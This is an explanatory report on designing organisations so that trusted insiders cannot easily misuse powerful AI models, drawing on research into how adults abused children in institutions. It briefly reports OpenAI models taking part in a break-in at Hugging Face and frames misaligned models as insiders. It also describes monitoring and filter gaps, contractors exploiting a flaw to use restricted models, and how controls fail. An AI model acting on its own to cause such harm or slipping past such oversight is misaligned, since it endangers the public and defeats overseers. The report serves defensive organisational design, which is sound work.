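# Designing organisations to resist trusted insiders misusing powerful AI tools

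## Trusted insiders and what they could do with a powerful AI system

Insider misuse is the deliberate use of authorised access for a harmful purpose that the organisation did not authorise, or that its leaders had no right to authorise. The problem is much older than computers. Bank clerks have embezzled from the accounts they kept, and intelligence officers have sold the secrets in their care. In schools, churches, sports clubs and care homes, adults have used trusted positions to harm the people they were supposed to look after. That experience led to safeguarding, the rules and practices institutions use to protect children and vulnerable adults, including from their own staff.

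Some people at organisations that develop or use advanced AI have access to systems that are more capable, less restricted or more widely connected than those available to the public. Most will never abuse that access. The challenge is to design the organisation so that abuse is difficult, without having to know in advance who might attempt it.

### Who counts as an insider, and what counts as misuse

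An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or people, such as an employee, a contractor, an executive or a repair person with a badge. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes anyone who used to have such access or who has knowledge of the organisation's resources.

CISA defines an insider threat mainly by harm to the organisation, whether or not the insider intended it. This definition does not quite suit the misuse of AI, for two reasons. An employee who uses the company's model to break into a stranger's email may harm the stranger but not the company. And unintended harm needs different remedies (training, better defaults, clearer warnings) from planned harm.

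Carelessness therefore falls outside the definition. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) gives an example of this everyday, non-malicious risk: CISA's acting director recently uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. The use of a stolen account also falls outside the definition, because the person using it has no authorised access. In practice, both are hard to distinguish from deliberate misuse. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software firm SailPoint, told SecureWorld that it is "incredibly difficult" to know whether activity under legitimate credentials comes from malice, a mistake or a compromised account.

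Outside attacks are easier to distinguish from insider misuse, except when an insider helps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that members of an online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. If that member lent the credentials, an insider was working with outsiders, which CISA calls a collusive threat. If the others took them, the member was a victim of theft. The access records might look much the same in both cases.

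An AI system can also cause harm without anyone directing it to. OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, took part in a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI learned of it only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that government agencies should treat such models as insiders, because a model with access to classified networks can leak or sabotage much as an official can. The comparison describes the damage well but is less useful for choosing safeguards, because an agency can't interview a model's former colleagues or rely on it to fear prison. A model that picks its own victim is a different kind of failure from insider misuse, in which an employee directs the model, though the same access limits and logs might catch both.

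### Three kinds of harm

An internal model is an AI model, or a version of one, that its developer uses in-house before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the harm that a rogue employee could do with an internal model into three groups.

An insider's most direct option is to use the model's capabilities. Delaney and colleagues have catastrophes in mind, such as the development of biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. An insider could also use the same access for smaller abuses, such as compiling a dossier on a former partner or watching a journalist, and these are probably the more common temptation.

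An insider could also secretly alter a model, perhaps by adding corrupted examples to its training data, or by tampering with the training code or the automated graders that score its answers. Delaney and colleagues point out that such changes may be hard to detect and could compound, because current models help produce the data and tests for future ones.

An insider could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own machines and train away its restrictions.

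This report focuses on misuse of a model's capabilities. It covers secret alteration of the model only where the same control applies to both, such as requiring a second person to approve a change. Weight theft gets less attention because preventing it is largely a matter of guarding files, and the developer has no control over a copy once it is stolen. Misuse happens on the organisation's own systems, one request at a time, so rules about access, approval and record-keeping have a chance to work on each request.

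### What insiders at a developer can reach

Staff at a developer get new models first. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and testing) that it made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026. By the time it announced the model on 7 April, its staff had had access for six weeks. Anthropic then offered the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, rather than putting it on general sale, because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

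Before opening the model to widespread internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review for the first time. The reviewers wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems, which is a separate concern from what staff might do with it.

A later case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released publicly on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* mentions that the company rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the precautions it took in-house: stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and a check on the model's alignment that could block internal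 use. The monitoring should also pick up a malicious employee's requests, provided someone is looking for them.

The length of the head start varies widely. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Delaney and colleagues think the typical period has since shortened. Some models are never released. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had supplied to customers by then. The gap on a broader index of capability was small, equal to about a month of progress.

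Insiders may also have access to helpful-only models, which lack the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers have good reasons to keep such versions, since refusals hide what a model is capable of. Anthropic, for instance, used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Some people must be able to use these versions for such testing to happen. For a would-be abuser, access to them may well matter more than getting a model before the public does. Anyone with a subscription can now use Astra, so an OpenAI employee's access differs from a customer's chiefly in what the model will refuse and who monitors its use.

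The third difference is what the model can access. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models and the employees who use them can often reach sensitive systems and assets, including training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls, private code and model weights. Members of the public who misuse a chatbot have to act on its answers themselves, whereas an employee's model may already have permission to change the code that trains its successor. Outsiders know little about how companies set these permissions, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) acknowledged a "significant information gap" on the subject in *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

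Many people can have privileged access, and not all of them are employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a gap in its own defences. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters. In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights and reached no customer data. It is unclear whether this was the episode that SiliconANGLE had reported.

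### What insiders at deployers can reach

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, usually one that another company built. A deployer's staff seldom see unreleased models, but they have access to the deployer's data and a tool that is very good at searching it.

*Risk of AI Abuse by Corporate Insiders Presents Challenges for Compliance Departments* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, describes ways insiders could misuse AI. Companies restrict the flow of information between departments so that, for example, a trader cannot read confidential files about a pending merger. If a company connects a chatbot to a large pool of its documents and messages, the chatbot may disclose this restricted information. A dishonest employee can look for such gaps while appearing to ask routine questions. Customer records are exposed in the same way if the chatbot can read them. Debevoise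 also warns of employees who tamper with a sales or investment model to improve their own figures, and of forged documents, voices or video that make it look as though a manager has approved a payment. The briefing lists possibilities rather than actual cases, and models have become far more capable since it was written.

Some insiders control how the system behaves for everyone else. A deployed model is given standing instructions about what it may discuss and do, and anyone who can edit them can quietly change the answers that thousands of customers receive. Administrators have similar power over permissions. With Astra, OpenAI lets a business customer's administrators choose which websites and applications the model may use, manage uploads and downloads, and require a person's approval before consequential actions. Those administrators can presumably remove these protections too.

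The people targeted by misuse have the most at stake when the insider works in government. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that US defence and national security agencies use AI for intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has passed 1.3 million users. An analyst with tools that can pull together a stranger's movements and contacts could use them on a neighbour or a political opponent.

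A few deployers also get models with fewer restrictions. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, it supplied the model to a small number of trusted partners with safeguards lifted in areas where the public version, Fable 5, would refuse. This removes much of the difference between insiders at those partners and insiders at the developer.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues analyse insider risk in terms of means, motive and opportunity. A person needs all three to do harm.

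Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to read a former partner's private messages. His motive is jealousy. He doesn't know how to break into an account, but he has the means because the company's model can show him how. He has the opportunity if he can use a helpful-only version of the model without anyone else's approval and nobody reads the record of the session afterwards. If he lacked the motive, the means or the opportunity, the messages would stay private.

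The jealous engineer in the example would once have needed his own skill at breaking in, but his employer's AI system can now supply it. Delaney and colleagues therefore measure an insider's means against what publicly available models already offer, because the organisation is responsible only for the capability it adds. They expect safety arguments that rely on insiders lacking the means to do harm to be the first to fail, because models keep improving.

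Organisations cannot easily tell what motivates an insider. Background checks and attention to warning signs help, but according to one assessment, even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and foreign agents are especially difficult to catch. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that stopping sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

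That leaves opportunity, which an organisation can choose to change and then test, for instance by having someone try to get round the controls. For AI models, Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a capable and widely connected model will have the means and the opportunity anyway. This argument does not apply well to employees, because an organisation can narrow their access without giving up the benefit of the model.

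### Four hard cases

An engineer who looks up an acquaintance in a customer database out of curiosity is committing insider misuse, even if he bears the acquaintance no ill will and passes nothing on. He meant to read something private that he had no business reading, and the intrusion is complete once he has read it. CISA describes intentional threats as acts for personal benefit or out of a grievance, and idle curiosity doesn't fit either description well. The engineer belongs in the same class as a bomb-maker in the sense that both deliberately used their access against someone, though the penalties should differ enormously.

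A researcher gives a regulator evidence that her company is hiding a dangerous flaw. CISA counts unauthorised disclosure as a form of insider threat, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the common definitions apply even to insiders who believe they are acting righteously. The definition used here requires a harmful purpose, so it excludes her, because she is warning someone who can act on the danger. Her good intentions would not excuse posting the model's weights online to prove her point, since she would be giving everyone a model she knows is dangerous. Much therefore depends on what she discloses and to whom, and legal protection for people who report wrongdoing tends to depend on the same things.

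Red-teamers are harder to judge because their authorised work, attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, looks like misuse. Suppose a red-teamer assigned to test whether a model will help with computer intrusion also asks it about pathogens. If she records the session and reports the result, she has exceeded her instructions, and her manager should raise it with her. It is misuse if she keeps the answers for herself, though the transcript could be identical. The Next Web reported that when Anthropic searched the contractor traffic that had gone unfiltered, it flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from its own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is mildly reassuring, but a transcript cannot show what its author meant to do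 with the answers. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

In the last example, a chief executive tells his engineers to give him a helpful-only model with the logging turned off, and uses it to dig for compromising material on a critic. On paper the organisation has authorised this, because he has the power to approve it, and the organisation may even profit. A definition that covered only broken permissions or damage to the company would exclude his conduct, so insider misuse also includes purposes that leaders had no right to authorise. His authority comes from the law, the company's constitution and its board, and extends only as far as they allow. The exact limits will sometimes be open to dispute, and people who report to him are badly placed to settle them.

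## How trusted adults have exploited access to children in institutions

Colleagues find teachers, coaches, priests and foster carers hard to challenge, as they do chief executives. These adults hold a position of trust, meaning a role that gives someone authority over others, or access to them, with little direct supervision. Most use it well, but some have used it to sexually abuse children. Public inquiries in Britain and Australia spent years examining how they did so in organisations full of other adults. The research for those inquiries is useful for designing organisations that rely on trusted staff, because it covers how abuse escaped notice as well as who committed it.

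### A study of 43 case files

Researchers for the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, a statutory inquiry into institutions in England and Wales, studied recent cases from the Disclosure and Barring Service, the public body that decides whether to bar someone from work such as teaching. Between September 2017 and June 2020, the service used its discretion to bar 544 people from working with children on grounds of sexual harm. Employers or regulators had referred them, and none had a conviction or caution that would have barred them automatically. *Child sexual abuse in contemporary institutional contexts* (Zammit, Senker and colleagues, 2021) analysed 43 of these cases in depth, involving 70 children. Seventeen of the cases came from education and the rest from youth and community groups, sports clubs, foster care, churches and other settings.

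The researchers chose the 43 from files with enough detail to analyse and deliberately included every suitable case involving a woman, so women make up 11 of the 43 adults but only 49 of the 544. They warn against treating this non-random sample as representative of any kind of institution or perpetrator. They call the perpetrators "alleged" because the service decides on the balance of probabilities and no criminal court had convicted these people of the conduct in question.

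Each file exists because somebody eventually reported the adult and an employer or regulator passed the report on. The files therefore omit abuse that nobody detected and cases where a manager successfully intervened early. Counts from the files cannot be used as rates for schools or clubs in general, but the files are a good source on how things went wrong.

### Reputation and grooming

Most of the adults had worked in their field for several years, and colleagues often thought highly of them. One teacher had received awards and a series of pay rises, and his headteacher had written to thank him for his excellent work. A former headmaster described another in a reference as "a talented and immensely likeable man".

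Being good at their jobs helped these adults exploit their access to children. Some took on pastoral duties or other extra roles, which gave them more time with children and made them look more dedicated. Three had helped develop or deliver safeguarding policies or training. Anyone who received a complaint had to weigh it against the adult's years of good work, and sometimes against a friendship or family tie. The head of one cathedral school worried that parents were putting a teacher's career at risk by going to the police about him.

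Not all of these abusers were popular. Children described a few as creepy, and members of one youth group had given an instructor an unflattering nickname that referred to earlier allegations. Charm is therefore a poor warning sign. So are winning awards and volunteering for extra duties, because many excellent teachers do these things too. An organisation can make sure that a person's standing does not affect whether anyone looks into a complaint about them.

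Some abusers worked hard to earn trust by grooming, which means gradually winning the confidence of a child, and of the adults around the child, so that abuse goes unsuspected. Many of the steps are harmless in themselves, such as a lift home, extra tuition or a small present. A stranger has to groom a child to get the access that a teacher already has. Zammit and colleagues explain that grooming in institutions serves more to make the abuse seem normal and to prevent the child from telling anyone than to gain access.

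An abuser can groom an institution as well as a child. Kaufman, Erooga and colleagues (2016), in *Risk profiles for institutional child sexual abuse*, reviewed more than 400 documents for Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse. They use the term "institutional grooming" for the process that makes a setting seem safe for children, or the adults in it seem above reproach, when an abuser is active there. This process influences parents, co-workers and managers. When a child reports abuse, the people responsible for acting may already be convinced that the accused is trustworthy.

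### Informal contact and private places

In almost all of the 43 cases, the adult had developed an informal social relationship with the child. Colleagues seldom found this odd because they had similar relationships themselves. Staff gave children lifts, went with them to pubs or fast-food restaurants and messaged them on social media. Some institutions took this friendliness as a sign of commitment and rewarded it. Many had a written social media policy, but enforcement was often poor. If most staff ignore a rule against private messages, a manager can no longer infer anything about a person from the fact that they broke it.

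The abuse took place on the institution's premises in only nine cases, usually in a secluded spot such as a disused classroom. More often, the adult used a car, a hotel or a private home. Much of the contact was online, often through Snapchat, where messages soon disappear. Screenshots later helped some parents and staff to make a report.

A father told the manager of one sports club that a coach was abusing his daughter. The manager later explained that the club could only monitor what went on inside the club, which left contact elsewhere unmonitored. A glass panel in an office door doesn't stop a coach from contacting a child by phone late at night, so a club that wants to protect its players has to regulate contact between adults and children wherever it happens.

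### Concerns that nobody put together

A low-level concern is a worry about a colleague's conduct that falls short of an allegation but that an organisation records to spot patterns. In 34 of the 43 cases, staff, children or parents had some awareness or concern about the adult before the formal disclosure that led to the referral. Sometimes this was only gossip, or unease about how close a teacher had become to one pupil. Many people told no one in authority, for reasons such as not wanting to cause a stir.

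When a concern did reach a manager, the response tended to be mild. Institutions took some action in 11 cases, such as giving advice on professional boundaries, supervising the adult more closely or issuing a written warning, but the behaviour continued in all 11. This result was almost inevitable because the researchers found their cases in barring files, and a warning that worked would probably never have led to one.

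Information about earlier incidents got lost, so each employer or manager dealt with an incident that looked minor in isolation, and nobody had the whole history. Managers often gave verbal warnings without writing them down, and written warnings expired. One school gave a teacher a final warning over sexual activity with an 18-year-old student, then deleted it from her record after two years. She later behaved similarly with a child in her care. Another employer kept warnings on file for only a year, so a later incident did not trigger automatic disciplinary action. Faith organisations circulated a warning against hiring one man, who then found work with children in schools.

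Delay could expose more children to abuse. A parent told one sports club's welfare officer about a coach who had already raised concern by contacting young female members on social media. The officer responded by reminding all the coaches of the policy on private messages. The club took no further action for a year, and at least six young people reported that the coach had abused them during that time. A general reminder avoids accusing anyone, but it leaves the person who caused the concern free to continue.

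These fragments look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The files contain only people the service later barred, so they cannot show how many innocent teachers attracted the same gossip. A record of small concerns is therefore better suited to prompting a conversation or a closer look than to establishing guilt.

### Do abusers take the job to reach children?

Concentrating on recruitment makes sense if most abusers join an institution with a plan, but even perfect recruitment would miss any who form the intention only after they have settled in.

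The criminologists Richard Wortley and Stephen Smallbone divided perpetrators into three types in 2006:

- A predatory perpetrator abuses children frequently and over a long period, and has well-practised ways of finding and exploiting vulnerable ones.
- An opportunistic perpetrator has the same motives but is more inclined to observe limits, whether his own or those around him, and offends when a chance presents itself.
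- A situational perpetrator has no other record of offending and begins as an adult, in response to stress or to cues in his surroundings.

These labels describe how the abuse comes about and do not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. Wortley and Smallbone based them on men who had offended outside institutions, so applying them to teachers and coaches takes some guesswork. Usage also varies. Kaufman and colleagues, for example, use both "situational" and "opportunist" for people with no consistent sexual attraction to young children who take advantage of access, privacy and authority.

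The evidence is mixed on whether most institutional abusers are predatory. Marcus Erooga and two co-authors found that 53 per cent of a sample of 21 had not been aware of any sexual interest in children before they offended. In an earlier study by Joe Sullivan and Anthony Beech, 90.2 per cent had been aware of such an interest, and 56 per cent of that group said working with children had been all or part of their motive in choosing a career. Kaufman and colleagues, who report both results, think differences between the samples may explain the disagreement. Other findings are also hard to reconcile. Smallbone and Wortley reported in 2000 that chronic offending was uncommon and that there was relatively little long-term planning, but in a study of priests who had abused children, 69 per cent had begun abusing before they entered the priesthood.

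Proeve, Malvaso and DelFabbro (2016), in *Evidence and Frameworks for Understanding Perpetrators of Institutional Child Sexual Abuse*, conclude that no typology is well enough supported to predict who will abuse. They also point out that the overwhelming majority of research covers only known perpetrators. This could bias the results in either direction. Careful planners are presumably harder to catch, so they would look rarer than they are, while prison samples probably overrepresent persistent offenders.

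A substantial number of institutional abusers probably did not join the institution planning to abuse, though these studies cannot show whether they are the majority. Institutions therefore cannot rely on screening recruits alone, particularly as criminal-record checks find only people the authorities already know about.

### Four dimensions of risk

Parkinson and Cashmore, also working for the Royal Commission, set out to compare institutions instead of individuals. Parkinson and Cashmore (2017), in *Assessing the different dimensions and degrees of risk of child sexual abuse*, distinguish four dimensions of risk:

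- Situational risk comes from the opportunities that a setting offers, such as the chance to be alone with a child unseen or to form a close physical or emotional relationship.
- Vulnerability risk comes from the characteristics of the children. It is higher where many of them have an intellectual disability, a history of maltreatment or a strong reason not to tell anyone.
- Propensity risk comes from a higher than average concentration of adults who are inclined to abuse. The main factor is the proportion of men on the staff, because most perpetrators are male. The great majority of men who work with children do not abuse them, and Parkinson and Cashmore do not want institutions to avoid hiring men.
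- Institutional risk comes from the organisation's own character. Examples are a culture that discourages complaints, leaders who put reputation ahead of children's welfare, and long friendships among staff that make an accusation hard to believe.

An institution can change some situational risks more easily than others. A school can stop teachers from giving individual lessons behind a closed door, but foster parents cannot avoid being alone with a child, because that is part of family life. Parkinson and Cashmore call this kind of risk unmodifiable and think that few institutional settings have it. In their view, a child-safe organisation is one that has reduced the modifiable risks as far as reasonably possible.

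They also separate the risk of an activity from the risk of the organisation that runs it. A charity's children's homes may have a long history of reported abuse, while its support groups for young mothers have drawn no complaints. A single rating for the charity would misrepresent both, and the controls the homes need might be pointless in the support groups.

Abuse requires an opportunity, so it cannot happen without some situational risk. Vulnerability affects which child an abuser chooses and how well that child can resist. Lowering situational risk should help even against a committed abuser, who will have fewer chances and be more likely to get caught.

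Parkinson and Cashmore describe their scheme as a theory that still needs empirical testing. They had essentially no data for comparing such different risks on a common scale, and some of their gradings rest on judgement. For instance, if vulnerable children tend to live in residential homes, existing figures cannot separate the danger added by the home from the danger added by the children's vulnerability. Experts disagree even about which ages are most at risk. Parkinson and Cashmore consider young children less vulnerable than those in upper primary and lower secondary school, whereas Kaufman and colleagues cite research that puts younger children at particular risk. The four dimensions can guide where to look for risk, but they cannot yet support a numerical score.

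### Situational prevention

Situational prevention means reducing harm by changing the setting to reduce opportunities for it, instead of trying to identify bad people. Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish developed the approach for crime in general, including burglary and robbery, and Wortley and Smallbone were among those who applied it to child sexual abuse. It assumes that offenders weigh their chances of success against the possible consequences, and that a crime requires a motivated offender, an available victim and the absence of anyone able to step in.

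The sociologist David Finkelhor had set out a similar model in 1984. He argued that for abuse to occur, an adult must want to commit it, overcome his own inhibitions, get past external barriers such as supervision, and overcome the child's resistance. As with means, motive and opportunity, an organisation can change the external barriers more easily than what its staff want. Stating the rules clearly can also make it harder for staff to excuse themselves. Some adults in the 43 files claimed not to have known they were in a position of trust, and the law at the time did leave out sports coaches and religious leaders.

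Typical measures include putting windows in classroom doors, restricting adults' access to changing rooms, banning private messages and requiring a second adult to be present. In Kaufman's version, the Situational Prevention Approach, staff work out the measures themselves. They brainstorm risks under headings such as high-risk locations, routine activities and policies. They then devise an affordable solution for each risk, decide which solutions are most urgent and draw up simple plans to carry them out.

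Some evidence suggests that settings affect behaviour. The most common victims of abuse by Roman Catholic clergy were adolescent boys, and Proeve and colleagues found that the priests' individual characteristics did not seem to explain this. Some evidence supports a simpler explanation, that churches gave men many more chances to be alone with boys than with girls without attracting concern. In 2013, Benoit Leclerc and colleagues found that having someone nearby who could have intervened did not always prevent abuse, but that penetrative abuse was 86 per cent less likely when such a person was present. This is a correlation, and abusers who act with other people nearby may differ from those who wait for complete privacy.

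Kaufman and colleagues cite research suggesting that some institutional perpetrators change their setting or strategy to keep their access to children. The large share of off-site abuse in the 43 files may mean that supervision on school and club premises drove abusers elsewhere, or that they had always preferred somewhere private. Situational prevention also has a drawback, because children benefit from adults who know them well, and some of that closeness also creates the risk.

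### What evaluations have measured

The obvious test of a safeguarding programme is whether fewer children come to harm, but other results are much easier to measure. Kaufman and his colleagues spent four years adapting the Situational Prevention Approach for Boys & Girls Clubs of America, a youth organisation with more than 4,100 clubs. Sixteen clubs in Florida, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon tried it, working on their own from a manual. They completed it without spending any money, and their average satisfaction rating was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". These clubs identified seven to ten times as many risks as clubs that carried on as usual, and introduced solutions for the risks they could control.

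These results, from an unpublished 2016 report by Kaufman, are a good sign that busy clubs with little money can do the work, but they do not show that children were safer. Staff who are asked to list risks will naturally list more of them than staff who are not, and Kaufman was assessing an approach he had designed himself.

Studies of training have a similar limitation. Some tested whether staff found a course acceptable and whether it was practical to run online. An evaluation of one programme for children used video scenes and found that 75 per cent of those who completed it could describe a way to escape or a firm response to the perpetrator. For a child, describing the right response to a stranger in a video is surely easier than resisting a coach their parents admire.

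Kaufman and colleagues state that policy changes have reduced abuse in some instances, but that researchers still need to determine how effective existing policies in schools and other organisations are. This is hard to measure, partly because organisations can count only the abuse they hear about. Suppose adults in a group of clubs abuse ten children in a year, and two of the children tell someone. The clubs then adopt a programme that halves the abuse and makes children more willing to speak. The next year adults abuse five children, and three of them tell someone. Reports have risen by half even though abuse has fallen by half. A programme that discouraged complaints could look successful because reports fell, even if abuse rose.

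Even when abuse really has fallen, it is hard to know why. After a scandal, an organisation may replace its leaders, tighten its recruitment and rewrite its rules at the same time. Clubs that volunteer for a new programme may already have been more careful than others. Known cases at any one club are rare, so a few years without any may be luck. Many victims disclose abuse only years later, so figures for recent years are incomplete.

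A stronger study would choose at random which clubs got the programme first, confidentially ask children in all the clubs about their experiences, and follow the children for years. It would need a large number of clubs, and the researchers would have to be ready to protect any child who disclosed abuse. Kaufman and colleagues nevertheless judge that wider use of situational prevention would probably do more than any other single measure to make institutions safer. Because the club trial did not measure abuse, their case rests mainly on what is known about how abusers operate and on the weakness of screening.

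## When a safeguard from one field works in another

Situational prevention was used against other crimes before it was applied to child sexual abuse. Wortley and Smallbone (2006), in *Applying situational principles to sexual offenses against children*, argued for extending it but acknowledged that they knew of no study comparing abuse before and after such measures. They called their proposals "necessarily speculative" and relied on what offenders had told them about how the abuse happened. Anyone who proposes the same measures for an AI company is one step further from the original evidence, so they need to make their reasoning explicit.

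### The argument and the objections to it

The argument for borrowing runs as follows:

1. An insider needs a motive and an opportunity to do harm. (Means matter too, but a powerful model increasingly supplies them.)
2. An organisation cannot reliably tell in advance who has the motive.
3. An organisation has a good deal of control over the opportunity.
4. AI organisations, like schools and churches, give trusted people access with little supervision.
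5. Controls on opportunity should therefore reduce misuse in AI organisations, as they probably reduce abuse elsewhere.

The claim about motive also holds for insiders who are forced to do harm. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced both men to help and took £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.) A manager in that position has a motive, which is to save his family, but it appears overnight, so no earlier check on his character could find it.

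An opportunity can also help create a motive. The convicted men Wortley and Smallbone studied were 32 on average when they first abused a child, an age at which many men start to look after children. Wortley and Smallbone infer that many of the men had no strong earlier inclination and that the situation helped prompt the offence. If this is right, limiting opportunity also reduces motive.

Motive can be hard to identify even when saboteurs show warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, in which 97 per cent had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand. In 92 per cent of cases the attack followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. But like the 43 case files, the study leaves out people who worried their colleagues and did nothing wrong. Suppose a company of 2,000 people has one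 saboteur, and 5 per cent of the others behave worryingly in a given year. Even if the saboteur is certain to do so too, managers will have about 101 people to look into, and about 100 of them will be harmless.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, are also doubtful about predicting insider threats. They report that security staff still struggle to find valid and reliable signs that someone is becoming a threat. They add that most known insiders became threats only after joining the organisation, when recruitment checks were over.

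Determined people also find ways round controls on opportunity. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. How much this matters depends on the insider. Wortley and Smallbone expect removing temptations to stop many opportunists, who are unlikely to look for another target. A committed predator will treat an obstacle as a challenge and may only be delayed. Delay has some value, because each extra step gives colleagues another chance to notice. But an organisation with committed adversaries also needs controls that they cannot inspect or alter from inside.

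Engineers at an AI company are less like a teacher alone with a child if a security team monitors their networks, though practice surely varies between companies. But monitoring helps only if someone responds to it. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but the guards had grown tired of false alarms, and nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the building. AI companies can have similar lapses. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractor platforms for nearly a year. Acharya and Delaney judge in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the industry's security is probably too weak to protect internal models from sophisticated adversaries.

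AI companies have good grounds to look for controls that limit opportunities for misuse, but a measure may work in a school for a reason that does not exist in a software company. To decide which controls to adopt, companies need to know how the settings differ.

### How misuse of a model differs from abuse in an institution

Helplines and other safeguards that depend on a complaint can help protect children because abused children sometimes tell someone, even if only years later. These safeguards are much less useful against insiders who misuse AI tools. If an engineer reads a stranger's messages, the stranger may never find out, and if he uses a model to design a pathogen, there is no victim until someone releases it. The organisation therefore has to look for misuse itself.

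Institutional abuse also tends to go on for a long time. *Reporting Child Sexual Abuse within Religious Settings* (Harper and Perkins) recounts evidence to a Dublin inquiry, where one priest admitted abusing more than 100 children and another said he had abused children about once a fortnight for over 25 years. A safeguard that takes effect after the abuse has begun can still protect other children. But a single misuse of an AI model could do most of its damage at once, so the worst cases need controls that take effect before the act. Smaller abuses, such as prying into acquaintances' lives, probably recur much as they do elsewhere.

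Schools and AI developers also have different adversaries. Wortley and Smallbone used criminal records to class 23 per cent of the men in their sample as persistent sexual offenders, 41 per cent as opportunists with earlier convictions for other crimes, and 36 per cent as situational offenders with no earlier convictions. The records probably understate persistence, because many offences never reach court. Much of the abuse also took place within families, but even among the men who had abused children outside their own family, only 8 per cent said they had volunteered for a children's or youth organisation to gain access.

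An AI developer may face a foreign intelligence service. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), states are trying to infiltrate American AI companies by recruiting insiders and applying deceptively for remote jobs, and the background checks that most technology companies buy are not good enough to stop them. Martin and Mercer consider insiders working for a capable outside power potentially the most harmful kind. Such insiders may have money, training and a prepared cover story, so a measure that works by making people hesitate will have little effect on them. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly the level that should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, but not better-resourced opponents.

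An AI company can record every request that an employee makes to a model, and every answer. No school could do the same for conversations between teachers and pupils, and few parents would want it to. The record covers only activity on the company's own systems, so it can miss an employee photographing a screen or remembering an answer. Situational prevention can also apply to misconduct that involves computers. *Child sexual abuse material in child-centred institutions* extends the approach to staff who view or share illegal images, on the grounds that the setting strongly shapes this behaviour too.

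Finally, an AI system can do work that once required accomplices. Recruiting them is dangerous, because anyone approached may refuse, boast about the plan or go to the police. An employee with a capable model can give it the programming and research instead, and a helpful-only version will not object. The change is more in scale than in kind, since conspiracies among insiders accounted for only about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Most of those insiders already managed without help from colleagues, but what they could do alone was limited, and Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to increase the damage dramatically. Rules that require a second person therefore become more valuable, because an insider who no longer needs accomplices might otherwise act without a witness.

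### A three-part test

These differences make it unwise to copy a whole safeguarding system, but some of its parts may still work. Three questions help to decide whether a particular control will carry over:

- By what mechanism does the control work in its home field?
- What conditions does the mechanism need?
- Do those conditions hold in an AI organisation, or could the organisation create them?

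A window in a classroom door is a simple example. *Final Report Recommendations*, from the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, includes a standard that physical and online environments should minimise the opportunity for abuse. Wortley and Smallbone suggest glass panels in the doors of interview rooms.

A classroom window onto the corridor deters abuse without physically preventing it. Anyone in the corridor might look in at any moment, so an adult thinking of abusing a child there has to expect a witness. The window barely affects an honest teacher and may protect her from unfounded suspicion.

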